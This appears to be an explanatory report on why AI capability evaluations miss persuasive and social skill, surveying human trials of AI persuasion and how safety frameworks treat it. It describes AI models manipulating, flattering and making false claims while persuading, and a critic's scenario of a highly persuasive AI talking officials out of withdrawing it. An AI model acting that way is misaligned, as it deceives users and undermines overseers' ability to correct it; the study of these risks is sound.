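# Why evaluators miss social and persuasive competence in AI systems

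## What capability tests are and what counts as social skill

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Evaluators use such tests to describe a new model or to decide whether it is safe to release. Many of the tests cover work that a computer can check, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem. But the language models behind today's chatbots also argue, flatter, bargain and guess what people feel. These abilities are part of social competence, meaning skill at understanding and influencing people. Social competence is harder to test because success depends on what happens in another person's mind, and it is unclear how much of it the usual tests measure.

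### Who runs the tests and what depends on them

The companies that build AI models run many of the tests themselves. They typically test a model before release and publish the results in a model card, which also describes the model's training and limitations.

Governments test models too. Britain has its AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. In May 2026, under an earlier name, the office signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the purpose was to find cybersecurity risks before the models come out. In August the White House settled the details of a set of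 voluntary tests that measure hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Outsiders can't easily tell whether any American government test covers persuasion. The White House had still not released its testing framework on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), and by November CAISSI had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

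Independent specialist firms and research groups also do some of the testing, though often at a developer's invitation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)*, a 2026 proposal for an accrediting body, argues that safety claims rest entirely on tests run by companies or by vendors they select. That is overstated, since governments now run their own tests, but a model card is still a company's account of its own product.

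Companies and governments partly base major release decisions on the results of capability tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The results often affect these decisions through a safety framework, a developer's published rules on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when one appears. Under many of these rules, the company adds certain safeguards or holds a model back if the model reaches a certain level of ability, so an ability that nobody tests cannot trigger them. In 2025 several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

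### Four families of skill

Persuasion means trying to change what a person believes or does, whether honestly or dishonestly. A friend who talks a smoker into quitting is persuading. A shop assistant who tells every customer that the jacket fits is using flattery. In AI models, researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this is inaccurate or against the users' interests. Reading people means working out what someone believes, wants or feels from what they say and do, as when a host notices that a guest would like to go home. The last family, negotiation and alliance-building, involves winning agreement from people who have interests of their own. Examples include haggling over a used car and getting two colleagues to support a proposal before the meeting starts.

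The families overlap in practice, since a negotiator who misreads the other side will bargain badly. They have not received equal attention. Bengio and colleagues' glossary has entries for persuasion, manipulation, deception and sycophancy, but none for negotiation or reading people.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Much persuasion is harmless or useful, so an evaluator looking for danger needs to distinguish between kinds of persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines persuasion broadly, as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and then divides it by how the influence works.

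Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its main street to cars, and a chatbot is trying to win over a resident who opposes the plan. If the chatbot supplies accurate traffic counts and accident figures and lets the resident weigh them, it is using rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the resident's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. It may exploit biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresent the facts. The chatbot would be manipulating the resident if it said "only people who don't care about children oppose this." Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, for instance by inventing a petition that all the neighbours have signed. Coercion, which is distinct from manipulation, forcibly restricts a person's choices, as a threat to publish the resident's private messages would do.

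These definitions build on earlier work from the same company. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. They also point out that honest argument can lead to harm. For example, someone may use good reasons to persuade a parent to serve a child a nutritious meal when neither of them knows that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

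Researchers also disagree about what counts as manipulation. Bengio and colleagues define it by the target's lack of full awareness or understanding, whereas Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind define it by what the influence does to the target's reasoning. A guilt trip that the target recognizes but gives in to anyway fits the second definition better. Two careful evaluators could therefore read the same transcript and report different amounts of manipulation.

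### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as harmful even when it fails, because the attempt disregards the person's right to think a decision through. If the attempt succeeds and the person acts against their own interests, that is a further harm. An evaluator who wants to cover both harms needs a different measure for each.

Capability is what a model can do, and how well, under specified conditions. Propensity is how often it does something under given conditions, such as ordinary use with no instruction to manipulate anyone. If 30 out of 400 replies contain an appeal to guilt or some other manipulative cue, the propensity in that setting is 7.5 percent. An evaluator can calculate this from transcripts alone. Efficacy is how much an attempt at influence changes what people believe or do, so measuring it requires human participants. A model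 could appeal to guilt in every reply and convince nobody, and in DeepMind's experiments the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success.

The distinction matters most for flattery. Language models can clearly pay compliments, but evaluators need to know how often they do so when the honest answer would be unwelcome. A test designed to find the upper limit of a model's ability doesn't measure this.

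### Why persuasion has no answer key

A coding task comes with an answer key, or something close to one. An evaluator asks the model for a function that sorts a list, runs the function on 3, 1, 2 and checks that it returns 1, 2, 3. Real tests use many more inputs and can still miss a bug, but the check takes seconds and anyone who repeats it gets the same result.

There is no such check for a persuasive message. The same paragraph about traffic accidents may persuade one resident and irritate another, and the wording alone does not determine which. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation succeeds only if a person changes their view, so a test of the model's output alone cannot show whether it worked. There is often no correct answer to compare the resident's final opinion with. The evaluator also cannot simply repeat the test on the same resident, who has already heard the arguments.

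Recruiting people takes time and money, so evaluators often use substitutes that measure something other than a change in a person's views. A simulated participant is a language model that plays the person to be persuaded, and an AI judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Researchers can also ask people how convincing a message seems. This measures its perceived persuasiveness, which may differ from how much the message changes anyone's views. Or they can collect preference ratings, in which a user or a paid rater picks the better of two answers or gives a thumbs up or down.

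### Measuring a persuasive effect

To measure that change directly, researchers run an experiment. They assign people at random either to talk with the AI or to join a control group that does not, and afterwards ask everyone for their attitude on a numerical scale. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two averages:

**persuasive effect = mean final attitude after talking to the AI − mean final attitude in the control group**

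Here are invented numbers for the street closure example. On a scale from 0 (completely against) to 100 (completely in favour), the people who talked to the chatbot average 62 afterwards, and the control group averages 48. The effect is 62 − 48 = 14 points.

A study that asks people before and after the conversation still needs a control group, because their answers can change for other reasons. Suppose both groups started at 45. The chatbot group then rose by 17 points, but the control group rose by 3 without talking to the chatbot, perhaps because the questions made people think about the matter or because a local newspaper ran a story that week. Counting all 17 points would therefore overstate the chatbot's effect, and subtracting the 3 gives 14 again.

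The measured effect also depends on what the control group does in the meantime. If its members had read a leaflet in favour of the closure and finished at 55, the effect would be only 7 points, and it would show how much more effect the conversation has than a leaflet. Akbulut and colleagues made this kind of comparison, using static information cards in place of a chat. Readers who compare effects across studies therefore have to check what each control group did.

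The figure is more reliable when the study has more participants. People's opinions on a street closure vary widely. If the standard deviation, a measure of that spread, is 28 points in each group, then with 500 people per group the usual 95 percent margin of error on the 14-point effect is about 3.5 points either way. With 20 people per group it is about 17 points, so the study could not rule out that the chatbot had no effect. Persuasion is expensive to test partly because precise estimates require many participants.

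An average also hides how the change was distributed. An average shift of 14 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in five moved 70 points and the rest didn't move. The second case would worry an evaluator more if the people who moved had something in common, such as loneliness or poor health. A change in attitude also may not change behaviour. Someone who moves from 48 to 62 on a form may still not vote, so some researchers also measure behaviour, such as whether participants sign a petition or donate part of their payment to a cause.

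### The steps of a test

Evaluations of any ability follow roughly the same steps. The evaluator first chooses the ability to test, here the power to change a resident's mind about a local vote. The evaluator then designs the task by deciding who the model talks to, on what subject, for how long, and what the control group does. The next step, called elicitation, is to bring out the model's full ability through prompting, extra training or tools such as web search. A model that receives a vague instruction or declines to argue a side may look weaker than it is. After the conversations, the outcome is judged using participants' answers on the scale, a panel of raters or an AI judge. Finally, the evaluator assigns a risk level by comparing the 14 points with a threshold, a human campaigner's result or a previous model's result, and the developer decides how to respond.

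Evaluators can miss social skill at each of these steps. They may never choose to test persuasion, or may test it only in a single short exchange when the model's strength is in long conversations. Weak prompting can hide an ability that a determined campaigner would find. The judge may score a well-written message that persuades nobody above a plain one that works. If the safety framework has no risk level for persuasion, even a large measured effect may not affect the release.

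Overestimates are just as possible, and a developer that leaves persuasion out may have a considered reason. Participants in an experiment are paid for their attention and usually hear one side, while a voter at home can close the window or hear the opposite case from a neighbour an hour later. An evaluator who prompts a model to be as forceful as possible learns little about how it behaves with ordinary users. Bengio and colleagues warn that capability evaluations may over- or underestimate persuasive effects. In the street closure case, we therefore don't know whether a better-prompted chatbot would have moved people by 20 points, or whether the same chatbot would have moved actual voters by 3.

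## How persuasive AI proves when its effect on people is measured

The most demanding trials so far set AI models against people who persuade professionally or competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They published the results in June and added a follow-up survey in November.

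In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a partner who argued for a set position, and then rated it again. Software randomly chose an AI model or a human persuader as the partner, while a control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person. The median conversation took six turns and 14 minutes.

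### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

The human persuaders came from five groups. Random laypeople came from the same recruitment site as the participants. Selected laypeople had won a four-round online persuasion tournament, and elite debaters had competed at world championships. The fourth group was 43 of those debaters, who returned for the second experiment after coaching. They had a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record and see what the AI would have said at key moments. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations each over their careers.

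The experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised live and competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead. These conditions mattered because any AI would have looked good against unmotivated opponents.

The AI models moved opinion by about 14 points relative to the control group. With the experiments pooled, that was 8.2 points more than laypeople and 4.6 more than elite debaters. Compared only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 points, and by 4.1 after coaching. The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, 5.9 less than the AI models. The researchers estimated how much individual persuaders differed within each group and found nobody who did better than the AI average.

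The setting favoured the machines in some ways. Everyone had to type, the chat window blocked pasting, and human persuaders couldn't draft a message while they waited for a reply. A canvasser who is good on a doorstep may be much less persuasive in a chat window. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that speech and face-to-face contact could change the result, though they point to studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages. All the persuaders were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so the result may not extend to a friend or a family doctor.

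### Donations to charity

The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked either to Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the same firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The researchers picked that charity to suit the canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023.

Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something and raised the average gift among those who gave. Donations are better evidence of persuasion than answers on a form, because participants gave their own money. But £1 is a small sum, and people may be much harder to persuade when asked to set up a monthly direct debit.

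### Why the models win

Hackenburg and colleagues tested one explanation in their second experiment by having some participants talk to a model whose messages were about as short and as slow as a debater's. The models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target every day. For example, if the first half of the messages had averaged 60 words against a goal of 51, they would have asked for 42 in the second half.

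| Persuader | Average words per message | Average wait (seconds) | Points behind the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The restricted AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive. The restriction reduced the AI's effect from 14 points to about 10. Volume therefore seems to explain the AI's lead over the best humans, though most of its effect remained under the restriction.

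For the other test, the researchers counted checkable factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, human and AI, the average number of claims predicted the persuasive effect with an R² of 0.89, meaning that a fitted line accounted for 89% of the variation in the effect between groups. The relation was logarithmic, so going from 10 claims to 20 added about as much persuasion as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders.

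The restriction is stronger evidence than the link between claims and persuasion, because the researchers assigned the restriction at random but not the number of claims. That link also rests on only 13 averages, and longer messages have room for examples and answers to objections, which could explain part of it. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, and the link was as strong among the human persuaders alone.

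A possible rival explanation is that AI models persuade people by sounding certain. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked paid human persuaders and AI models to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. People followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, 67.5 percent of the time and human persuaders 59.9 percent. The researchers linked part of the gap to words of total certainty, such as "completely" and "totally," which Claude used more often. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same pattern, but their AI models used fewer such words than the humans did. Confident wording may matter more in a quiz, where the participant mainly needs to decide whether the adviser knows the answer.

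### What training and prompting add

An earlier and larger trial supports the explanation based on claims, and its researchers did randomize the persuasion strategy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The others told it to use a particular method, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or listening at length before arguing (deep canvassing).

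Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27 percent more than the 8.3 points for the basic instruction. Deep canvassing and moral appeals did worse than the basic instruction. Giving the model information about the person, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added less than half a point on average.

Extra training could raise persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. The most effective method used a second model, which learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from Meta's Llama family from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models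 at the time. An evaluator who tested the small model as released would have badly underestimated how persuasive a political campaign could make it. The method added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models.

Ordinary product updates can also change how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times more computing power would add only 3.2 points. A persuasion test can therefore go out of date when a developer updates a model under the same name.

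### The cost in accuracy

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they were initially opposed. About 30 percent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent across the trial.

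The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making many claims. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make information up, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. This fits the later trial with experts, where the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones (R² of 0.89 against 0.75). Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the partner had lied.

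Having to tell the truth can still limit a persuader. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. Models permitted to lie could substantially raise or lower belief in the theories. When the researchers told the models to provide only accurate information, they became far less able to promote the theories. This is probably because few facts support a false conspiracy theory, while plenty support each side of a dispute over housing policy. A model's score on policy issues may therefore not predict how well it can spread falsehoods.

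### Smaller effects in elections and earlier studies

A 14-point effect is large by the standards of political persuasion, and other trials have found smaller effects. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. The researchers ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The American conversations raised support for the candidate the model supported by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

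The same team tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs, where the effects reached double digits. People probably have firmer views about Trump than about psychedelics law, which would explain much of the difference. The American participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). Factual information was again among the strongest predictors of success out of the 27 strategies the researchers identified in the chatbots' messages. The chatbots used emotional appeals less often, and these worked less well.

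Some studies have found no advantage for AI over human persuaders. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared the two directly. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the street closure scale, with its invented standard deviation of 28 points, that would be about half a point.

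That result is compatible with the AI's later lead over experts, because the seven studies tested older models and mostly a different format. The models ranged from GPT-3 (2020) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025), and five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Seven comparisons used a single written message. In the *Science* trial, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a message from the same model. Two comparisons measured only perceived persuasiveness.

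The results behind the average also differ from one another, and about three quarters of that variation was more than chance would produce. One of the seven studies is an early version of the quiz study by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude was clearly more persuasive than people. In the follow-up to that study, people went along with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, about as often as with human persuaders. Hölbling and colleagues found that AI model, format and subject together accounted for most of the differences between results, but with only 12 results, a statistical model can find such a pattern by chance. "AI is about as persuasive as people" was a fair summary of the studies available by May 2025, when they ended their search, but it is a poor guide to newer models in conversation.

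The *Science* trial tested models up to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, the leading models of early 2025. Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that leading models from late 2025 outperformed standard campaign advertisements, though their performance varied. The experts faced several models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. Those experiments ended on 13 May 2026, so the results do not cover any model released since.

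### How long the effects last

Most of the change wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had talked to the experts and the AI models about policy to rate the same proposals again, and 2,782 did. Five to ten months had passed since their conversations, about ten for most of them. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation about four and a half months later.

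Follow-ups held sooner after the conversations found that more of the effect remained. A month after the conversations in the *Science* trial, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained, and in the American election study about a third did. The trials used different models and issues, so their figures don't form a single curve, but they suggest that much of the loss comes within the first few weeks.

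A lasting effect of 1.9 points from a single chat of about 14 minutes is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, and it could decide a close referendum if enough people had such a chat. It doesn't show what happens when someone talks to the same AI every day. The quiz by Liu and colleagues gives a small hint that a model that is good at winning one argument may be worse at keeping someone's trust. Each person faced the same persuader for ten questions in a row, and Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders but lost about one point of that lead per question. After people had seen through an attempt by Claude to steer them to a wrong answer, they followed it less, but they didn't do this with human persuaders.

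### What the trials leave out

These results are hard to use as a measure of social competence because the AI's lead over experts came largely from supplying more information than a person can type. Charm and insight into the other person seem to have contributed little. In the *Science* trial, personal details about the participant barely helped the models, and an instruction to listen first made them less persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the individual were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Human persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or listening than on facts in 71 percent of their conversations, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

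So a model could do very well in these trials and still be poor at noticing that someone is upset, or at building a friendship over months. A model that is good at flattery might also score no higher than a dull one that recites statistics quickly.

The experimental design may partly explain this result. In all three policy experiments with experts, the researchers told every AI model to persuade by providing information, so those experiments don't show how well the models persuade by other means. But the researchers chose that instruction because it had worked best in the earlier comparison, where models told to listen, tell stories or appeal to values were less persuasive.

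That comparison doesn't settle the matter either. An instruction to listen may fail because the model listens poorly, or because listening does little for anyone in a seven-turn conversation. The restricted AI's result is also hard to interpret, because it had to make its case with facts in messages of about 55 words, which isn't the best use of so little space. No one tested whether a restricted model would have done better by asking questions and building rapport.

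The explanation that AI persuades by giving information is also weaker when the goal is action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after talking to an AI. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The instruction to give information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for producing signatures, adding 16.2 points. Telling the AI to help people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and telling it to combine all the methods added 23.7.

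The researchers found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. They compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate correlation. Even so, a ranking of models by their effect on opinions may not hold for their effect on behaviour.

The charity result is the best sign in these trials that the models have persuasive skills beyond reciting facts. The AI beat the canvassers by a wider margin there than on policy opinions, even though information about an issue had been the weakest way to win signatures. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers, and better at getting them to plan a donation and commit to it step by step. This evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers told the AI to explain what a donation achieves, which is also a kind of information,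 and didn't restrict the speed or length of its replies. People who have just been persuaded may also rate their partner highly on everything.

Most of the extra petition signatures came from people who already supported the cause. A good canvasser recognizes these people early and spends the conversation getting them to act. A model that learned to do the same could win many signatures while hardly changing the average opinion, so it would look like a weak persuader in a trial that measured only opinions.

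## How safety frameworks decide whether persuasion counts as a danger

When a developer finds that its new model persuades people better than professional canvassers, its safety framework determines whether it has to delay the release. Developers disagree about whether these frameworks should cover persuasion. OpenAI put persuasion on its list of tracked dangers in 2023 and took it off in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list.

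### What a place on the list does

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI picks the abilities it will track and writes a threat model for each, describing how the ability could lead to severe harm. It then sets two thresholds. A model reaches High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create an unprecedented one. Before a release, staff run automated tests on the model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can ask for deeper testing or recommend safeguards. Senior management decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

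On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had become the first to meet the Critical threshold for hacking. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model two days later and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful hacking. A persuasion test could not have led to these steps, because by then OpenAI had no thresholds for persuasion.

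### How OpenAI graded persuasion in 2023

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, a beta published in December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human effort, such as a long one-to-one conversation, and that a model could remove almost all of that effort. It therefore graded models by the kind of human persuader they could replace.

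A model rated low was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and one rated medium was about as persuasive as a typical newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A model rated high matched a "country-wide change agent," and one rated critical could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below with its safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it scored high or below.

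The results of the 2026 trials are hard to place on this scale. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat randomly chosen people, so they were at least medium. They also beat champion debaters and professional canvassers, but the scale has no step for such experts. OpenAI called the levels speculative and didn't define a country-wide change agent, whose influence presumably depends on fame, trust and a large audience as well as skill in conversation. An evaluator could reasonably have rated the models medium and approved their release.

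The category also covered tests of deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into things like revealing a password. The 2025 version keeps parts of these under other headings. OpenAI mentions social engineering in its description of long-range autonomy, and deception in its description of models that undermine their safeguards. Both headings are on a second list, of abilities that OpenAI studies but doesn't yet track. Neither this list nor the list of tracked abilities now includes the ability to change people's minds as a danger in its own right.

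### The five criteria

The 2025 framework, dated 15 April, introduced five criteria. OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable." OpenAI drew partly on an earlier framework from Meta. The criteria suit a bioweapon or a cyberattack well but are awkward for influence that works slowly and on many people at once.

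A risk is plausible only if there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to a severe harm. Persuasion probably meets this requirement. For example, if chatbots talked millions of parents out of a vaccine during an epidemic, thousands of children could die.

Severity is a harder test, because OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Under this definition, damage to democracy doesn't count in itself. If a chatbot campaign tipped a national election, nobody would die as a direct result, and the harm would have no obvious dollar value. An evaluator would have to trace a path from the vote to a war or an economic collapse, through decisions made by many other people.

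OpenAI counts a risk as measurable only if it can find or build tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm." The trials with thousands of participants show that researchers can measure persuasion, but it is less clear that the results track a catastrophe. Most of the AI's effect in the policy trials wore off within months, so the right figure depends on whether the harm happens the next day or the next year. Still, OpenAI accepts indirect measures for other risks. Its biological tests include questions about fixing problems in laboratory work, and answering those well is also several steps away from an attack.

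OpenAI counts a risk as net new if people could not have caused the same outcome with the tools of 2021. Propaganda existed long before then, but the definition also covers outcomes that were previously impossible at the same scale or cost. A 14-minute conversation with each of 10 million voters would take about 2.3 million hours, which would cost about £327 million at the £140 an hour that Hackenburg and colleagues paid their canvassers. A real campaign would pay less per hour, but it would still struggle to find enough staff. A chatbot could hold the same conversations far more cheaply, so persuasion seems to meet this criterion.

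The last criterion requires severe harms that "are immediately felt, or are inevitable", where inevitable means that no feasible remedy exists. The harms of gradual influence are not felt immediately, and democracies have remedies for bad persuasion, including rebuttals, journalism and elections. But people use these remedies only when they notice a problem. If millions of users drifted towards a chatbot's view of immigration over two years, the change could look like an ordinary shift in public opinion.

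OpenAI didn't say which criterion persuasion failed to meet. It wrote that the framework covers risks that meet its definition of severe harm and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion," which suggests that the main reason was severity. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" requirement could explain the decision.

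Neither reading explains why persuasion is also missing from the second list, the "Research Categories." OpenAI created this list for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the five criteria, in some cases because nobody can measure them rigorously. Persuasion seems to fit that description well. Listing it there would have committed OpenAI to developing threat models and tests without forcing the company to delay any release.

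### The case for handling persuasion elsewhere

OpenAI's alternative includes the Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, which prohibit using its products to manipulate political views. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company said it would also restrict the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. It argued that many persuasion risks need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on technical standards and state laws that would help people see where content came from.

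A good argument for this approach is that persuasion is hard to separate from ordinary usefulness. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, and few users will miss the answers. But the models in the trials persuaded people mainly by supplying many relevant claims quickly, which is also what they do when they explain a mortgage or a medical treatment. A company might therefore be unable to release any good model if it held back all the persuasive ones.

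The harm also depends heavily on who uses the model, how many people they reach and whether they hide their identity. A test before release reveals none of this, but monitoring can reveal some of it. For example, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) that it had banned accounts of Russian origin that were promoting a supposed expert community based in Israel. The operation had a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia, but it seems to have reached relatively few people. In October, the company described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*.

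Some people outside OpenAI agreed with the change. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an anonymous AI safety researcher told Fortune that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and that the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post otherwise highly critical of the company, also said the removal was right. Its author worried somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about models that change people's views.

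However, monitoring has gaps. The reports of banned accounts show that OpenAI catches some campaigns, but not how many it misses. The Russian operation in August relied on content such as social media posts and a website, while in the trials, conversation had the strongest effects. Monitoring for misuse is also designed to find people who break the rules, so it can miss a user gradually adopting a chatbot's opinions, since no one has broken a rule.

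A company can both test for a danger and monitor for it, as OpenAI does for cyberattacks and biological weapons. Testing persuasion before release would help the people who do the monitoring, because they would know how much damage a campaign they missed could do.

### The critics' replies

Mowshowitz accepted that society and other teams at OpenAI could handle the milder forms of persuasion, but he objected when it came to the worst cases. People must believe something is a harm before they will try to reverse it, and a sufficiently persuasive AI could convince them otherwise. For example, if officials deciding whether to withdraw a model consulted it, or consulted advisers who use it every day, a model at the critical level of the 2023 scale could persuade them that it was harmless. Labels on AI content or a public information campaign would not help much against such a model. He thought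 the problem would begin well below the critical level.

Nothing in the trials comes close to this, but OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework largely for abilities that its models didn't yet have. It said at the time that none of its models had reached a Critical level in any category. The lack of a dangerously persuasive model was therefore no reason to stop watching for one, and Mowshowitz's argument justifies at least including persuasion among the Research Categories.

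Another critic, Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and other institutes, told Goldman and Kahn that the decision didn't account for context, since persuasion may be extremely dangerous for children, for people who know little about AI and in authoritarian states. This is in effect an objection to the definition of severe harm. If a model talked one lonely teenager into self-harm, the result would be terrible but far below OpenAI's threshold.

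Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming, and wondered whether revenue was the motive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned more generally against companies downgrading a risk just as their models get closer to it. Neither offered evidence about OpenAI's motives.

Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe was more cautious. He said OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or deal with it through its existing rules on model development and use. He added that it remained to be seen how that would work in politics, because AI's persuasive power there was "still a contested issue." That was a fair description in April 2025, before the largest trials came out. Those trials have since shown that AI can change political opinions in experiments,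 but not how much it does so in real campaigns.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would stop assessing models for this risk before release. In the framework itself, however, OpenAI wrote that it would continue to study its models' persuasive and relational abilities. The framework sets no threshold for these studies, and its commitment to publish test results covers only the tracked categories.

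### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the European Union

On 22 September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation, its term for a threshold that calls for extra precautions. The level covers models that could be misused to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high ..." A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

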